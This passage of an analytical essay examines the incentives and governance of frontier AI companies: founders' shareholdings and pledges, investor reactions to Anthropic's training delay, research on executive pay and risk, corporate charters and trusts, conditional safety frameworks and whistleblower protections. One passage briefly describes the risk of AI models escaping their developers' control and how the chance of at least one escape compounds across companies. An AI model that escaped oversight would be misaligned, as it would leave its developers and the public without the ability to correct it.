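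The researchers could then change one thing at a time. They could remove the rival, and if the players then named a much lower ceiling, competition would explain part of the gap. They could shrink the prize to test whether the players' own rewards explained it, and show everyone the same record of past setbacks to test whether the players' beliefs did.

This experiment should also assign ordinary people at random to be players or bystanders, so that any gap in how much risk they accept comes from the role and not the person. The researchers could then repeat it with senior staff from AI companies as the players. A larger gap would suggest that the people who rise to these jobs accept more risk on other people's behalf than most of us would in their place.

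## Data on executives' stakes, temperament and risk-taking

Players in the race experiment could win a few pounds, while leaders of frontier companies stand to gain or lose billions of dollars. Public filings show roughly how much for some of these leaders. Researchers have spent decades studying whether large stakes lead executives in other industries to take more risk, and whether the kind of person who ends up with such stakes is more inclined to take risks.

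### What the leaders own and earn

Anthropic's prospectus listed 245,259,100 shares for Amodei at the end of September, according to Financial Express. The shares closed at $106.45 on November 30, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI, making his holding worth about $26 billion. Amodei and his six co-founders have pledged 80% of their Anthropic equity to charity. If he keeps the pledge, he will have about $5 billion left.

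The prospectus figure slightly overstates what he owns, because it includes shares he votes on other people's behalf, and he has since sold some of his own. International Business Times Australia's *Dario Amodei Net Worth* puts his remaining stake at about 237.3 million shares, or 1.3% of the company. That lowers the total to about $25 billion. A fifth of that is still about $5 billion.

His pay was nearly $18 million in 2025, mostly in stock and options, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. His shares gained about $3.5 billion on November 30 alone, nearly 200 times as much, so adjusting his salary would not make him more careful. The typical Anthropic employee could be worth more than $40 million after the share sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each*. A leader who wanted a pause would have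 to persuade these employees, among others, to accept it.

Zuckerberg owns roughly 13% of Meta and takes a salary of $1. In 2015 he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised to give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lives, through a company they control. Musk holds roughly two-fifths of SpaceX, which now includes xAI. In 2012 he signed the Giving Pledge, a public but unenforceable promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth. Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 and is now an employee. Alphabet doesn't publish his pay or shareholding, because American rules require this only for directors and a few top executives.

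Altman has no direct stake in OpenAI, only a "tiny, tiny sliver" through an old investment, he told Vanity Fair in an interview reported in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026). His salary was $66,000 in 2024, according to *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (Business Today, 2026), and he signed the Giving Pledge that year. He now thinks refusing equity was a mistake because it made people trust him less.

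Altman can still profit from OpenAI's decisions. A document that Musk's lawyers produced in court valued Altman's stakes in companies that had done business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion, according to Investor.bg's *Шефът на OpenAI Алтман притежава дял за над 2 млрд. долара*. The largest was a $1.7 billion stake in Helion, which is trying to build a nuclear fusion power plant. Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of around $35 billion, more than six times its previous one, Business Today reported. At that valuation, his stake would have been worth roughly $11 billion on paper.

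Altman took no part in OpenAI's formal decisions on Helion, and he testified that he had stayed out of an earlier power agreement on both sides. Stepping aside addresses a particular contract, but OpenAI still needs more electricity as it trains larger models, and Altman owns a large stake in Helion, which hopes to sell it.

### What a pledge changes

How much a pledge to give away money weakens an executive's motive to launch depends on how much she values that money. If she gains 10 from a successful launch and loses 100 in a disaster, launching benefits her on average only when the risk of disaster is below 9.1%. If her whole gain is money and she values every dollar equally, giving up 80% cuts the gain to 2 and lowers that threshold to about 2%.

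Economists often assume instead that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount to a person's well-being, so going from $5 billion to $10 billion is as good as going from $25 billion to $50 billion. A founder who keeps a fifth of her shares still doubles her money when the share price doubles, so the pledge hardly weakens her wish for a higher price. And if she stopped caring about money after the first few hundred million, money wasn't motivating her before the pledge either.

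A founder may also care about the causes she supports. Amodei's pledged shares were worth about $20 billion at the November 30 price, and a higher price would pay for more of what he wants to fund. This motive is generous, but it favors speed as much as a selfish one does. According to The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*, Anthropic has also promised 5% of its shares to a fund that could help communities hurt by automation. The board may add another 2% each time the company's valuation rises by half, so the fund would also gain most if Anthropic grew fast.

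The pledge doesn't reduce the founders' control of Anthropic. Each of the seven has one vote over their joint controlling share, however many ordinary shares they own. They also keep the influence of deciding where $20 billion goes and the standing of having built the technology. No pledge of shares reduces the part of G that comes from non-financial rewards like these. When the interviewer asked Altman whether he does the job for power, he said that "would be closer to true", and added that he wanted the most interesting and impactful job in the world and to leave a mark.

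Anthropic calls the founders' pledges voluntary, revocable and not legally binding, according to UNN's *Anthropic founders received nearly $2 billion during a record IPO* (2026).

Anthropic's seven founders each sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering, for about $280 million before tax. They seem to have chosen that number to raise $250 million each at $74, the middle of the original price range. Amodei sold only 1.4% of his holding, so he still has an enormous amount to lose on paper. But if Anthropic failed, he would still be richer than almost anyone alive, which limits how much a failure could hurt his standard of living.

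Amodei may be able to sell much more in 2027. Founders can sell up to 29% of their stakes after Anthropic's first-quarter results or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever comes first, according to the German stock-market article *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026). For Amodei, that would be about $7 billion at the November 30 price. This gives the founders a reason to want a high share price next spring. Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen found in 2017 that companies tended to slow the growth of their research spending in years when a lot of the chief executive's equity was about to become available to sell. At a frontier AI company, executives might instead be tempted to release an impressive model sooner.

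### Whether investors punish caution

If investors sell when a company slows down, a leader who wants to wait has a reason to keep going. Anthropic's share price seems to be a test of this. The shares rose $14.57, or 15.9%, on November 30, the day Amodei's essay disclosed the training delay.

To find out how much of a rise like this comes from a piece of news, financial economists use an event study. They estimate how far the share would have moved anyway and subtract that from the actual change. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of American shares, rose 1.45% that day. If Anthropic normally moved in line with it, about 14 percentage points would be left to explain. But AI shares were recovering from a sell-off, and Alphabet rose by more than 7%, according to Expansión's *Wall Street rebota con Anthropic y Nvidia, pero cierra noviembre en rojo* (2026). Compared with Alphabet, the unexplained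 part is less than 9 points. (Alphabet is an awkward comparison, because it is a rival that might gain from Anthropic's delay and also owns 13.4% of Anthropic.)

Even 9 points could be noise. Researchers usually use months of trading to learn how a share normally behaves, but this was Anthropic's seventh day on the market. The shares had fallen 9.1% on the second day. On November 27, the last trading day before the announcement, they rose 11%, according to finanzen.at's *Stock Market Today, Nov. 27* (2026). Swings this large would hide a true effect of 3% in either direction, which was around $40 billion of Anthropic's value.

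Anthropic also joined MSCI's share indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that track them had to buy its shares (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*). The German investment bank Berenberg estimated that funds following all the major indexes could buy more than $19 billion of Anthropic's shares in its first month (Wang, 2026, *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indices*). It's unclear how much the MSCI-related buying raised the price on November 30, because MSCI had announced the change more than a week earlier and other traders could have bought in advance. SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100 (The Standard, 2026, *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride*).

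Another German article, *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), lists two more possible causes: reports of a coming announcement about encryption and speculation that November's revenue had beaten expectations. *Anthropic-Aktie* quotes the investment site Motley Fool as saying outright that the essay wasn't driving the price.

Anthropic had already disclosed in its October prospectus that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month, and warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Investors who read that still paid $83 a share, above the planned range of $70 to $78. On November 30 they also learned that training would start in January at the earliest, that Amodei wanted a law to slow the whole industry, and that Anthropic would briefly hold back new models from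 its own capabilities research. They might have liked the proposed law because it would bind Anthropic's rivals too.

The blog Tech Trenches acknowledges the MSCI problem and concludes only that the market didn't treat a six-week delay as a cost. Even that is slightly too strong, because the shares might have risen by 20% without the essay. Amodei also chose which delay to make and when to publicize it. Leaders will tend to announce delays that investors will accept, so a good reception for a six-week delay is weak evidence of how investors would receive a six-month one.

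Better evidence would come from many unexpected delays at several listed companies on days without other big news. Few such cases exist, because Anthropic is the first major frontier developer to list its shares as a separate company.

Investors may influence managers more through quarterly profit targets than through their reaction to a single announcement. In 2017, the accounting researchers Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel found that workplace injury rates were roughly 5% to 15% higher at American companies that had met or barely beaten analysts' profit forecasts than at those that had missed or comfortably beaten them. Managers who were close to a target seem to have pushed workers harder or spent less on safety. Altman says OpenAI would accept a fall in its share price if it missed its profit targets after listing ("Then it falls"), but he risks nothing by saying so while the company is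 unlisted.

### Stock options and product recalls

Much of the research on pay and risk concerns stock options, which give an executive the right to buy shares at a fixed price. Suppose she may buy at $100, today's price. A safe plan would keep the price at $100, and a risky plan would take it to $130 or $70 with equal chances. Shareholders get an average of $100 per share either way. Her option is worth nothing under the safe plan and $15 on average under the risky one, because she doesn't use it if the price falls.

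In 2015, Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak studied whether stock options also make executives careless about safety. They followed several hundred chief executives of American companies in industries that the Food and Drug Administration regulates, such as food, drugs and medical devices. Companies that paid their chief executives more in options were more likely to recall products, and recalled more of them. The link was weaker for founders and long-serving chief executives.

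Of the executive-pay studies described here, this one comes closest to the public's concern, because an unsafe drug hurts customers as well as shareholders. But the researchers didn't assign pay at random. A board that wants fast growth may both grant stock options and rush products to market. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of carelessness, because a careful company may recall a product that a careless one would leave on the shelves.

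Kelly Shue and Richard Townsend (2017) used a natural experiment to estimate how stock options affect executives' risk-taking. Many companies fix their option grants several years ahead, so the value of a grant can change for reasons unrelated to the executive's plans, such as the start of a new grant cycle or a shift in share prices across the industry. A 10% increase in the value of new options raised the volatility of the company's shares by about 2.8% to 4.2%. A share that usually swings by 30% a year would then swing by about 31%. Most of the extra risk came from the company borrowing more.

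An American accounting rule that took effect in 2005 raised the reported cost of options, and companies cut them sharply. If options had been causing risky behavior, investment and borrowing should have become safer afterwards. But Rachel Hayes, Michael Lemmon and Mingming Qiu found little evidence in 2012 that they did.

Options can also change what kind of risk executives take. Gerard Sanders and Donald Hambrick studied 950 American chief executives in 2007 and found that those with more options invested more and produced more extreme results, with more big losses than big gains. Together, these studies make it likely that options encourage some extra risk, though the effect with the strongest causal evidence is small and mostly financial. The evidence that options endanger customers comes from weaker methods.

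### Bank chiefs before 2008

In a 2011 study of nearly 100 American banks, Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz tested whether owning a lot of shares makes executives more careful, since a disaster would ruin them too. In 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options in the bank worth more than eight times a year's pay. Banks whose chiefs had incentives closer to shareholders' did no better in the financial crisis, and by some measures did worse. Banks that paid more in options or cash bonuses did no worse.

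The bank chiefs hadn't sold their shares before the crash. On average they lost at least $30 million each, and the median loss was more than $5 million. People who knew they were gambling with other people's money would probably have sold first. The losses fit better with executives who took risks because they believed their banks were safe, rather than because they had different goals.

Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann (2010) found that the top five executives at two of the banks that failed, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, came out well ahead between 2000 and 2008, despite large losses in 2008. Over that period, bonuses and share sales brought the five executives a total of about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and $1 billion at Lehman, far more than the shares they had held at the start were worth.

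Both findings can be right, because an executive can believe in her bank while years of bonuses make her less eager to check whether she is right. But Bebchuk and colleagues studied only two banks, chosen because they had collapsed, so their figures can't show that executives who cash out more run riskier banks. Fahlenbrach and Stulz compared banks across the industry, so their result is the stronger evidence on ownership.

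Like the chief executives in the larger study, Amodei has so far cashed out very little. His $25 billion stake still may not make him careful if he is wrong about the danger.

### How chief executives differ from other people

A leader might also accept more risk because of temperament. In a study published in 2013, John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Manju Puri gave psychological tests to more than 1,000 American chief executives. One question presented a hypothetical choice between keeping their current income for life and taking an even chance of doubling it or losing part of it. About 10% of the chief executives refused the gamble even when the possible loss was only a fifth of their income, compared with about 64% of ordinary Americans in their fifties and early sixties in an earlier survey.

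The gap is very large, but some of it must come from wealth, since a chief executive whose income fell by a fifth would still live very well. The two surveys also took place years apart, and many executives didn't respond. More than 80% of the chief executives scored as very optimistic on a standard test. The more risk-tolerant chief executives made more acquisitions, but attitude to risk made no clear difference in the race experiment.

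Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate looked for overconfidence in how chief executives handled their own stock options. Most of a chief executive's wealth and career already depends on one company, so she should usually exercise her options once they are well in profit and invest the money elsewhere. Someone who holds them until just before they expire seems to be betting that the shares will keep beating the market. In a 2008 study of 394 large American companies, chief executives who did this had 65% higher odds of making an acquisition. When they announced a deal, the buyer's shares fell by 0.9% on average, compared with 0.12% for other chief executives.

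David Hirshleifer, Angie Low and Siew Hong Teoh found in 2012 that overconfident chief executives spent more on research and got more patents per research dollar, though only in innovative industries. Shareholders in a technology company may therefore want an overconfident leader. The public also benefits from useful inventions, but it bears the risks that the leader underestimates.

Tolerance for risk raises the chance of disaster a leader will accept, while overconfidence makes her underestimate that chance. Nobody has published psychological tests that measure either trait in AI leaders. Amodei, who has publicly put the chance of things going very badly at 25%, doesn't sound unaware of danger in general. He could still be overconfident in a narrower way, since he and his rivals each seem to believe that their own company is the safest.

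### Founders whom nobody can outvote

Most of these studies are about hired managers whose boards can dismiss them and set their pay. The results on options apply best to people like Hassabis and to senior researchers with large stock grants. They apply poorly to Musk and Zuckerberg, whose existing shares matter far more to them than anything a pay committee could add. This is consistent with the finding that the link between options and recalls is weaker among founders.

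Malmendier and Tate's measure is also unreliable for founders. Zuckerberg may keep his shares for the control they give him, whatever he thinks of their price, so the measure could label him overconfident without evidence. In 2017, Joon Mahn Lee, Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Hailiang Chen avoided this problem by studying what chief executives of large American companies wrote on Twitter and told investors. Founders used more optimistic language than hired managers, and their earnings forecasts were more often too high. This result applies more easily to the AI leaders, since everyone leading the five companies would count as a founder except Hassabis, who founded DeepMind but later sold it.

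Studies have linked powerful owners to both more and less risk-taking. Mara Faccio, Maria-Teresa Marchica and Roberto Mura found in 2011 that European companies took less risk when their largest shareholder had most of their wealth in one company. This suggests that a founder with nearly everything in one AI company would be careful with it. But Luc Laeven and Ross Levine found in 2009 that, across 48 countries, banks with more powerful owners took more risk. This may be partly because depositors and governments bear much of the loss when a bank fails. Frontier AI companies are more like the banks when an accident would mostly hurt outsiders, and more like the European companies when it would mostly destroy the business.

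A founder with voting control still has to pay the company's bills. Anthropic has committed to spend about $70.7 billion on computing over the 12 months from the end of September and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, UNN reported. Its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that pace. The share sale left it with plenty of cash for now, but it will need to keep growing to meet the later commitments. These commitments work much like debt, which was the main source of extra risk in Shue and Townsend's study, and they create pressure for earlier releases whoever holds the votes.

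Voting control can also protect a founder from people who want more caution. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. According to The Straits Times, the company had spent years resisting shareholders who tried to raise the issue at its annual meetings. Those shareholders wanted something close to what much of the public wanted, but Zuckerberg had enough votes to turn them down.

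## What company charters, trusts and safety rules allow

Zuckerberg could turn those shareholders down because of Meta's charter, the legal document that sets out a company's classes of shares and how it chooses its directors. No charter can list every AI model a company might train. The economist Oliver Hart, who shared the 2016 Nobel Prize with Holmstrom, studied contracts with gaps like this. He argued that because people can't foresee everything, it matters who has the right to decide what a contract leaves out. If a lease doesn't mention solar panels, for example, whoever controls the roof decides whether to install them.

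Most escalation decisions fall into such gaps. The table shows who has formal power over them at each company, what the overseers learn and what they stand to gain.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | SpaceX (xAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can remove the chief executive | The board | The board | Alphabet's management | The board, which Zuckerberg's votes elect | The board, which Musk's votes elect |
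| Who can block a training run or release | The chief executive or the board | The chief executive or the board; a Foundation committee can also halt a release | Google's management or Alphabet's board | In practice, Zuckerberg | In practice, Musk |
| Who appoints the board | Trustees elect most directors; the founders' share decides the other seats | The Foundation's directors, who choose their own successors | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half of Alphabet's votes | Zuckerberg | Musk |
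| What overseers are told | Trustees get notice of some major board actions | The committee's chair can attend the company's board meetings | What management reports to the board | What management reports to the board | What management reports to the board |
| Money at stake | None for trustees; about $1 million for one director, $25 billion for Amodei | 26% of the stock for the Foundation; no direct stake for Altman | Page's and Brin's Alphabet shares | About 13% of Meta for Zuckerberg | About two-fifths of SpaceX for Musk |
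| Who can change the rules | The trustees and the company, or founders and employees together | The Foundation, after notice to two attorneys general | Page and Brin | Zuckerberg | Musk |

Mark Zuckerberg has the final say over nearly everything at Meta, as Elon Musk does at SpaceX. If a Meta director voted to dismiss Zuckerberg, he could replace her at the next board election.

Google's structure is only slightly different. Hassabis reports to Alphabet's management, which answers to a board. Google's founders, Page and Brin, together have enough votes to elect that board. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, partly because they didn't want one company to control very powerful AI, but Google ended the talks in 2021. None of these three companies has an outside body that can stop a release on the public's behalf.

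### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share that lets its trustees elect and remove most of Anthropic's seven directors. According to Financial Express, the trust is meant to have five trustees with backgrounds in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Anthropic picked the first trustees in 2023, and they now choose their own successors. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. In a statement Anthropic published when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined, Shah praised his experience in law, governance and international affairs. Backgrounds like these are good qualifications for overseeing a large company, but they don't equip someone to judge whether a particular training run is safe.

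Suppose the trustees decided that Anthropic should delay its January training run until the summer. They couldn't order this themselves, because the trust appoints directors and gives advice but doesn't set strategy, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. They would first have to persuade the directors they had chosen. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them with people who agreed. The new majority could then order the delay and dismiss Amodei if he ignored it.

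All this takes time, so the trustees would have to know about the training run early enough to act. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by the trust's lawyers, describes a right to advance notice of certain board actions that could significantly change the company. A merger would clearly count, but starting to train the next model might not, since Anthropic does that routinely and the chief executive may not need a board vote for it.

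The seven founders control the Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including elections for the board seats that the trust doesn't fill. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If they can't reach a majority, its votes are generally cast in the same proportions as those of the ordinary shareholders. Amodei therefore can't control Anthropic alone the way Musk controls SpaceX. But the other six founders, who would have to outvote him, are his sister and five colleagues who left OpenAI with him.

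The founders lose this share if the number of remaining founders stays below three for 90 days in a row and another 450 days then pass, about a year and a half in all. The trust would keep its board majority, and ordinary shareholders would decide the other seats. The board would also split into three groups with three-year terms, according to a Reuters story on KSL. This would make it harder for a hostile shareholder to take over quickly.

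#### Who can overrule the trust

From the start, Anthropic's arrangement included what the company calls a failsafe, which lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter (2026) call it a "kill switch" in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained in 2024 that Anthropic hadn't published the details, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

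In June, when outside investors seemed most likely to overrule the trust, Gioino (2026) covered this problem in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. The prospectus Anthropic filed in October makes its insiders look more important. Employees other than the founders get Class E shares roughly in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity, and these shares carry votes only on certain special matters. The founders and employees can overrule the trust if they vote together.

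So the people best placed to disable the trust are those it is supposed to restrain. This would probably affect a dispute over pace before anyone voted, because trustees who expected to lose would have a reason not to start one. In the forum post *What should I say publicly about accountability*, a business ethics professor called the trust the best remaining way to hold founders to their mission, but feared that founder control would overtake it once Anthropic went public. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, it is also unclear what would happen if the trustees tried to change course because they thought the founders were no longer devoted to safety.

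The employees might side with the trustees. Many of them joined Anthropic because they were worried about AI, and several of its leaders signed the July petition. But they also own a lot of stock, and they would lose money as well as time in a long delay.

#### The directors and their committees

Trustees can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, but the directors they choose can. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, whom the trust put on the board in 2025, has 9,410 shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They were worth about $1 million at the November 30 price, which is very little for a billionaire. A charitable fund he set up also expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering. He couldn't spend the fund's profits on himself, but he might still care how much it has to give away.

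Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee made up of Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Narasimhan works in an industry where a regulator must approve each product before it can be sold. The committee can examine a planned model and advise the rest of the board, but stopping the model would normally require a majority of the directors.

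Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and does not require its nominating committee to consist entirely of independent directors. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the committee, so a manager helps propose directors even though the trust is independent of management.

### OpenAI's Foundation and the attorneys general

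OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so it couldn't restructure in 2025 without dealing with the officials who oversee charities in Delaware and California. That October, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published the terms on which she wouldn't object to the restructuring. Under those terms, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Its safety and security committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own thresholds would permit it.

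The committee's power to stop a release is the clearest that any outside body has at these companies. Its power over training is less clear. It may review how OpenAI develops models, but its explicit power to halt applies to releases. If the committee thought a model too dangerous to release, OpenAI's researchers might still use it to build the next one.

The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings and receives the information that its directors get. This separation matters because the two boards share most of their members. A director on both could approve a launch for the company and then review it for the Foundation, and would have to admit a mistake to stop it. The terms required only two Foundation directors, including the chair, to stay off the company's board, and gave OpenAI a year to arrange this.

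The Foundation also has money at stake. Its 26% stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion at the company's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, and it plans to spend that money on causes such as curing diseases. A conscientious director might therefore see a delay as taking money from patients. Anthropic's trustees don't face this problem because the trust's share has no financial value.

The attorneys general, unlike any trustee or committee, can go to court to enforce the Foundation's duties as a charity. OpenAI also promised to tell them in advance about significant changes to its governance. Both are elected, so they are the only people in the table whom voters can remove. But they represent only two states, and voters choose them mostly for their views on crime and consumer protection.

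It's also unclear what a court would make OpenAI do. Musk sued the company in 2024 for abandoning its mission, but a court dismissed his case in 2026 because he had sued too late. The court never ruled on whether the mission binds the company, as Variant's *AI Governance* notes.

### What a public benefit corporation has to do

An ordinary Delaware corporation can turn down a profitable launch if its directors think caution will pay off later. A public benefit corporation's directors can do so even if they expect shareholders to lose money in the long run. If the directors of Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, delayed a model for a year and a shareholder sued over the lost sales, they could defend the delay by saying they had weighed her financial interests against the company's stated purpose, as the law requires.

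The law requires much less than it permits, because the statute doesn't fix how much weight directors must give to shareholders, the public or the stated purpose. A court will accept their decision if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a choice that a person of sound judgment could have made. Under this rule, owning shares in the company isn't a conflict by itself, so Amodei's shares don't prevent him from voting on a launch that might add billions of dollars to his wealth.

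Anthropic's purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". This is hard to enforce because a director could use it to justify launching a model early, since it might help to cure diseases, or delaying it in order to act "responsibly". Variant gives examples of purposes that would be even harder to enforce, such as the egg company Vital Farms' aim of "bringing joy to our customers".

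Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and the law's minimum stake has very different effects at the two companies. Anthropic is listed, so a group of shareholders needs only $2 million of stock, or about 19,000 shares at the November 30 price. A campaign group could raise that. OpenAI is unlisted, so they would need 2% of the company, which was $10 billion at the October 2025 valuation. (Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, lets listed companies require up to 3% of the shares before anyone can sue directors on the company's behalf. At a valuation of $1.75 trillion, that would be more than $52 billion.)

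The court would still apply its generous test to a lawsuit over a launch, and would probably not rule until long after the launch. The directors also have to report to shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but Delaware doesn't require an outside audit of the report. A company can also give up the status. xAI started in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the same form, and had dropped the status by May 2024, while Musk was criticizing OpenAI for putting profit ahead of its mission.

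### Safety rules that depend on what rivals do

Safety frameworks are supposed to guide the decisions of the people whom a company's charter puts in charge. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recalls that people compared this to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering toward them. A critic of the company remembered employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast".

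Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would delay development if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company also separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular public reports on risk.

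This is a conditional commitment, a promise of caution that lapses or loosens if rivals don't keep to the same standard. Other companies had already written similar clauses:

| Framework | What can loosen the rule | Limits on loosening it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
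| Google, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | None specified |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI must announce the change, avoid adding meaningfully to the overall risk and stay more careful than the rival |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic isn't ahead, or its leaders don't think the risk is significant | Anthropic's public risk reports |

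Meta's February 2025 framework has a similar effect, though less obviously. Meta would stop developing or releasing a model if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival had already released a model that could enable the same catastrophe, Meta's model would no longer be unique, and the rule might not apply.

OpenAI's limits are the strictest of these. Its April 2025 framework also divides dangerous abilities into two levels. A model with "high" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "critical" capability also needs them during development. The chief executive or someone he designates decides after hearing from an internal advisory group, and the board can reverse the decision. Even under this framework, then, whoever first judges whether a rival has been careless enough to justify loosening a safeguard also wants to keep up with that rival.

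#### When a lone pause would help

The best argument for these clauses is that a lone pause may achieve little. When Anthropic changed its policy, Jared Kaplan told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop training while competitors went ahead. A company that stopped alone could also lose the researchers, customers and political influence that it uses to make AI safer. A conditional promise is at least more honest than an unconditional one that the company's leaders would abandon as soon as it hurt the business.

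This argument is stronger for some dangers than for others. If one company has released a model that can help a terrorist make a virus, a second company that withholds the same help doesn't reduce the danger by much, because the terrorist needs only one such model. But each new model adds to the danger that some model will escape its developer's control. If each company runs a separate 5% risk of this, the chance that at least one model escapes rises from 5% with one company to about 23% with five. A company that cites its rivals' carelessness to excuse its own therefore adds to this second danger.

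The clauses make less sense for this second kind of danger, but the companies haven't restricted them to the first. OpenAI's clause covers self-improving AI as well as biological and cyber threats. But its condition about overall risk should rule out the worst cases if the company applies it strictly.

The clauses can also reinforce each other. Suppose three companies rate their safeguards out of 10, with two scoring 8 and the third scoring 3. Under a rule like OpenAI's, the two careful companies could both drop to 4 and still be more careful than the third. If the third then dropped to 1, they could drop to 2. The least careful company would determine how far the others could lower their safeguards, even though it had made no promise itself. Without the "stay more careful" condition, the others could drop to its level.

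Anthropic's newer condition has a different weakness. By Amodei's own account, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so their leaders can nearly always say they aren't clearly ahead. The promise applies mainly when a company would lose little by pausing. This makes some sense, since a company with a comfortable lead can use it to work on safety without letting a less careful rival pass. But the promise gives little protection in a close race, which is when race models predict the most corner-cutting.

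Companies could also make conditional commitments to be more careful. A company might promise to delay its next training run by six weeks if every rival agreed to the same delay and let evaluators check. If the rivals refused, the company would not have to delay, and they would find it harder to blame competition for their own speed. The promise would have to comply with antitrust law, though a public offer by one company raises fewer problems than a private agreement.

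#### Two sets of rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about eight minutes, so the embarrassment would probably hurt more than the fine. The law lets companies decide most of what their frameworks say, which gives their lawyers a reason to promise less.

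Both OpenAI and Anthropic now have a second document for legal purposes, separate from their main policies. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* quotes Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, who accused Anthropic of being the first to write a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, the law does least to constrain internal deployment, which is also the stage outsiders find hardest to see.

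Amodei replied to Calvin with a list of his own that included holding back the model Mythos, aggressive filters against biological misuse and support for the California law. Some of these cost Anthropic a good deal. They are evidence that its leaders can be careful when no rule forces them to be. So is the six-week training delay in November, which came after the company had dropped its promise to pause. But a promise is most useful to the public when the leaders would rather break it, and voluntary caution doesn't help then.

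The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Hart, an expert on incomplete contracts, signed it, which suggests that Anthropic's own incomplete contract didn't reassure him. People who want AI to develop faster also signed, so it is hard to treat the statement as a single argument about pace.

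### Staff who speak up

Trustees, regulators and voters can't object to a decision they don't know about. In June 2024, a group of current and former AI company staff pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks that worried them weren't illegal. Until May 2024, OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that threatened their vested shares if they criticized the company. OpenAI then dropped these terms and said it had never taken anyone's shares back.

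The California law fills part of the gap by protecting employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and keep their directors informed.

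A weaker safety framework gives less protection to employees who report problems, as well as to the public. Suppose a safety researcher discovers that her company started using a model internally before finishing its tests. If the company's published framework promised to finish them first, the company may have broken the law, and she can report that. If the framework doesn't mention internal use, she has to argue that the model poses a specific and substantial danger, which is much harder with half-finished tests.

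The act doesn't cover every useful witness. An engineer who isn't responsible for safety gets only California's general protection for reporting illegal acts. The act gives neither her nor a safety employee special protection for going to a journalist. And no law can fully protect someone who holds tens of millions of dollars in company shares, because the shares may fall if people believe her warning.

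In November 2025, the European Union's AI Office opened an anonymous channel for reports about AI models. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect workers across the United States who report dangers from AI, including some that aren't illegal. The bill would matter most to staff outside California, or if Congress overrode that state's law.

### What embedded evaluators can do

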